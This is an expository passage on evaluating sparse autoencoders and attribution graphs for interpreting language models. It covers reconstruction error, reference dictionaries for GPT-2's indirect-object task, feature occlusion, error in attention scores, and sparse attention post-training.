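A remaining loss of 0.10 can be important because it is an average over all tokens. It could come from a small error on every token, or from an extra loss of 5 on 2% of tokens, in which case the dictionary would miss some behaviour almost entirely. For example, Kissane and colleagues' layer 11 SAE recovered more of the loss on ordinary text than their layer 1 SAE, but only the layer 1 SAE preserved the model's performance on the indirect-object task.

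*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, describes a good balance of sparsity and reconstruction as "necessary but not sufficient". *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) supports this with six SAEs trained at one site in Gemma-3 1B. It tested how well the effects of separate features predict their combined effect on the model's behaviour. Across three behaviours, including the indirect-object task, reconstruction error had almost no correlation with errors in predicting the direction of the combined effect (−0.11 to −0.01). A direct measure of how far the effects fail to add up correlated more strongly with these errors (0.27 to 0.43). The sample is small, but it shows that lower reconstruction error needn't make feature-based predictions more reliable.

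### Reconstructed but not interpreted

Even a nearly perfect reconstruction can consist mostly of features that nobody has explained. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) interpreted fifteen SAE features as encoding the names in the indirect-object task. These features accounted for only 30.7% of the variance in the activation at the last token, while the full SAE accounted for 99.7%.

The study interpreted the ten features most selective for names, which explained 21.2% of the variance, while the ten with the highest activations explained 84%. Much of the variance may concern grammar or topic and have no effect on which name the model chooses, so the difference doesn't measure how much of the mechanism the study missed. But showing that the other features are irrelevant would require an intervention.

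### Dictionaries built from known concepts

It is hard to judge a learned dictionary when nobody knows the features it should contain. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, got around this by building a reference dictionary for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. They described each sentence by three attributes: the correct name, the repeated name and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute, they averaged the activations on sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. The feature for "Mary" as the correct name is

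$$u_{\text{correct}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\,a \mid \text{correct name is Mary}\,] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

where $a$ is an activation such as one head's query or output. The reconstruction is the overall average plus three such features, one per attribute. Makelov and colleagues then trained SAEs on the same activations and compared the two kinds of dictionary on approximation, control and interpretability.

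For approximation, they first replaced the activations with their reconstructions and checked how much of the model's average logit difference of 3.3 remained. They also ran the reverse test, removing the reconstruction and keeping only the average and the error. If the error contains nothing useful for the task, the model should then do as badly as it does with the average alone. The reference dictionary and the SAEs trained only on sentences from the task did well on both tests. SAEs trained on general web text did not, so their errors still contained information the model needed.

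To test control, Makelov and colleagues (2024) tried to change one attribute, such as the correct name, by removing some features and adding others. An edit succeeded if the model then predicted the same token as it did with the real activation from a sentence with the new attribute. In the first version of the paper, they report that edits with the reference dictionary succeeded more than 80% of the time, although each swapped only one feature for another. With SAEs trained on web text, edits often had to change 32 or more features to have a noticeable effect. Some of these edits removed nearly the whole reconstruction, so they show little about whether the dictionary separates one attribute from another.

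That version also reports that SAEs whose feature directions stayed random, with only the rest of the network trained on the task, gave about as much control as the SAEs trained on web text. The researchers had not tuned their SAEs thoroughly, so better training might have changed this result.

Newer SAE designs improved the results in the 2025 version. SAEs that keep only the few largest activations came close to the reference dictionary when limited to the same two changes per edit, as did gated SAEs, which determine separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. But these SAEs were trained only on sentences from the task. Makelov and colleagues also studied a small model trained on children's stories, using SAEs trained on the model's general training data, and changing up to eight features still didn't match the reference dictionary. Researchers need general dictionaries to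 study behaviours they don't already understand, and the evidence for those dictionaries is weaker.

The interpretability test compared the sentences that activate each feature with sets of sentences defined by the attributes. Many features matched one of these sets with an F1 score above 0.8, so precision and recall were both above two-thirds. Some of the sets covered several names, so a match didn't always mean that a feature represented a single name.

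The comparison depends on choosing the right attributes. For example, the reference dictionary records which name comes first, but in the test sentences this always coincides with the name's position relative to "and".

### Occlusion and over-splitting

Makelov and colleagues also describe two ways SAEs can go wrong. In one, called occlusion, the SAE learns features for one attribute and largely misses another that is slightly weaker in the same activations. They found this in the queries of name-mover head 10.0, which contain both the correct name and the repeated name. Both names affect the model's output, since removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5.

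The researchers trained SAEs on these queries with 16 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity penalty. The best SAE found a reasonably matching feature for 85% of the correct names, but none found one for more than 10% of the repeated names. When the researchers weakened the correct names in the queries, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. This is good evidence that the SAEs missed the repeated names at least partly because those names were weaker.

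The order of the names has only two possible values, but the SAEs often represented it with ten or more features, each active on a small set of sentences with no clear theme. Overfitting can't fully explain this over-splitting, because different random seeds and training sets produced similar features more often than chance would. In a toy model with two clusters of activations, an SAE with many features could reach a lower training loss than one with a single feature per cluster, so more training on the same objective wouldn't necessarily fix the problem.

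Occlusion matters for explanations of attention because the missing names affect where the head attends. Makelov and colleagues used their reference dictionary to split head 10.0's attention scores into pairs of features, and only three kinds of pair contributed much:

| Query and key features | Token attended to | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated name with repeated name | first mention of the repeated name | lowers attention |
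| Order with order | both names | distinguishes the two names |
| Correct name with correct name | the correct name | lowers attention |

The last row is surprising because it means a name-mover head partly suppresses attention to the name it is supposed to copy. Since it suppresses both names, it seems to rely on their order to choose between them. The query's information about the correct name comes from two name-movers in the previous layer, 9.6 and 9.9, which don't suppress the correct name in this way.

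An SAE with the occlusion described above would have few features for the first row. That part of the score would end up in the error terms or be attributed to features that mean something else.

### How error enters an attention score

Reconstruction error causes more trouble in an attention score than in a layer's output, because a score multiplies two vectors that each contain an error. Splitting each vector into a reconstruction and an error gives four products, and only one of them is free of error. Suppose that the features supply 90% of what the head reads on each side, and that the error supplies the other 10% in the same direction. The error-free product then makes up 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the score, and 19% has no explanation in terms of features:

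| Captured on each side | Score explained by features | Score in terms with error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 81% | 19% |
| 80% | 64% | 36% |
| 70% | 49% | 51% |

These percentages refer to lengths, but researchers usually report variance, which is based on squared lengths. An SAE that leaves 10% of the variance unexplained has an error about 32% as long as the variation it is meant to reconstruct, since $\sqrt{0.10} \approx 0.32$. The effect on the score depends on the head, whose matrices may remove or amplify the error. Error terms can also have opposite signs and cancel, so a small total doesn't prove that each one is small.

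Features can explain a high percentage of each attention score without explaining why a head attends more to one token than another. Suppose token A scores 10.0 and token B scores 9.0, and the features account for 9.0 of A's score and 8.9 of B's. They explain at least 90% of each score, but only 0.1 of the 1.0 difference between them. A actually gets about 2.7 times as much attention as B, but would get only 1.1 times as much if the scores came from the features alone.

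A large error can also be harmless if it falls at a token that gets almost no attention. According to Wynroe and Sharkey, much of the variation in scores occurs at such tokens. The total share of a score that comes from the error terms is therefore a poor guide by itself. A better check is to remove those terms at every position, apply the softmax and compare the resulting attention pattern with the real one.

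This check isn't possible for every study. Makelov and colleagues, like Liu and Deng, leave the error terms out of their expansions. Kamath and colleagues include the error terms in each list of contributions, but don't report what share of the attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku these terms make up overall.

### Where the trace stopped in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In an attribution graph, the part of an activation that the features miss appears as an error node. It can strongly influence later features, but it has no description, and researchers can't trace it back to earlier features.

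Error nodes kept Kamath and colleagues from tracing where the "correct answer" features come from in the multiple-choice example. The graph shows what information the model probably uses, but not how it combines the question and the option to determine that B is right.

The researchers had already chosen residual-stream SAEs partly to limit such errors. When they tried attention output SAEs and multi-token transcoders, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. If 20 layers each added an unrelated error of length 1, the total error would have a length of about 4.5. A residual-stream SAE reconstructs the residual stream afresh at each layer, which avoids this build-up but still leaves an error each time.

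### Making the model's attention sparse

Another approach is to change the model so that there is less to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* describes further training that closes most of the connections between tokens. For each head and each pair of tokens, it adds a gate that is either open or closed:

$$A'_{ij} = g_{ij} A_{ij}, \qquad P(g_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q_i \cdot k_j}}$$

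A closed gate sets the connection to exactly zero, which a softmax weight can approach but never reach. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a chosen target. The method automatically closes more gates when the loss is below the target and fewer when it is above. A second loss term keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model.

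The researchers applied this to GPT-2 and to OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Connections left open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. A loss increase of 0.02 or 0.04 means the model gives the correct next token about 2% or 4% less probability on average. That is a small drop, and OLMo largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks, but the paper's claim to retain the original loss is only approximately true. Like loss recovered, this average can hide larger losses on rare behaviours. The GPT-2 experiments used passages of only 64 tokens, so they don't test attention over long distances.

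The altered models were much easier to analyse. On a prompt that required copying a string of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the altered GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. The researchers also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and drew ten attribution graphs. In the altered model, on average, 16.1 times fewer pairs of key and query tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads accounted for 90% of the attribution along a connection between two features. Computing these attributions for one graph took minutes instead of hours.

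This addresses the number of heads and connections, but not the errors in the features. The transcoders still replaced the MLP layers imperfectly, and an attribution graph of the altered model can have error nodes like any other.

The results also explain the altered model rather than the original. The extra training changes the model's weights and lets it reorganise how it moves information, as long as its predictions stay similar. The original might use 61 heads because most of them duplicate the other nine, or because it copies the letters in a different way. Similar answers aren't enough to tell which is true. In the paper's toy example, two small networks both learned to add two-digit numbers correctly, one with scattered attention and the other with a simple pattern of matching digits and carrying.

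Researchers would have to test an explanation in the original model before applying it there, for example by changing the same information in the corresponding heads. They wouldn't need this step if developers deployed the sparse model instead, because the explanation would already be about the model in use.
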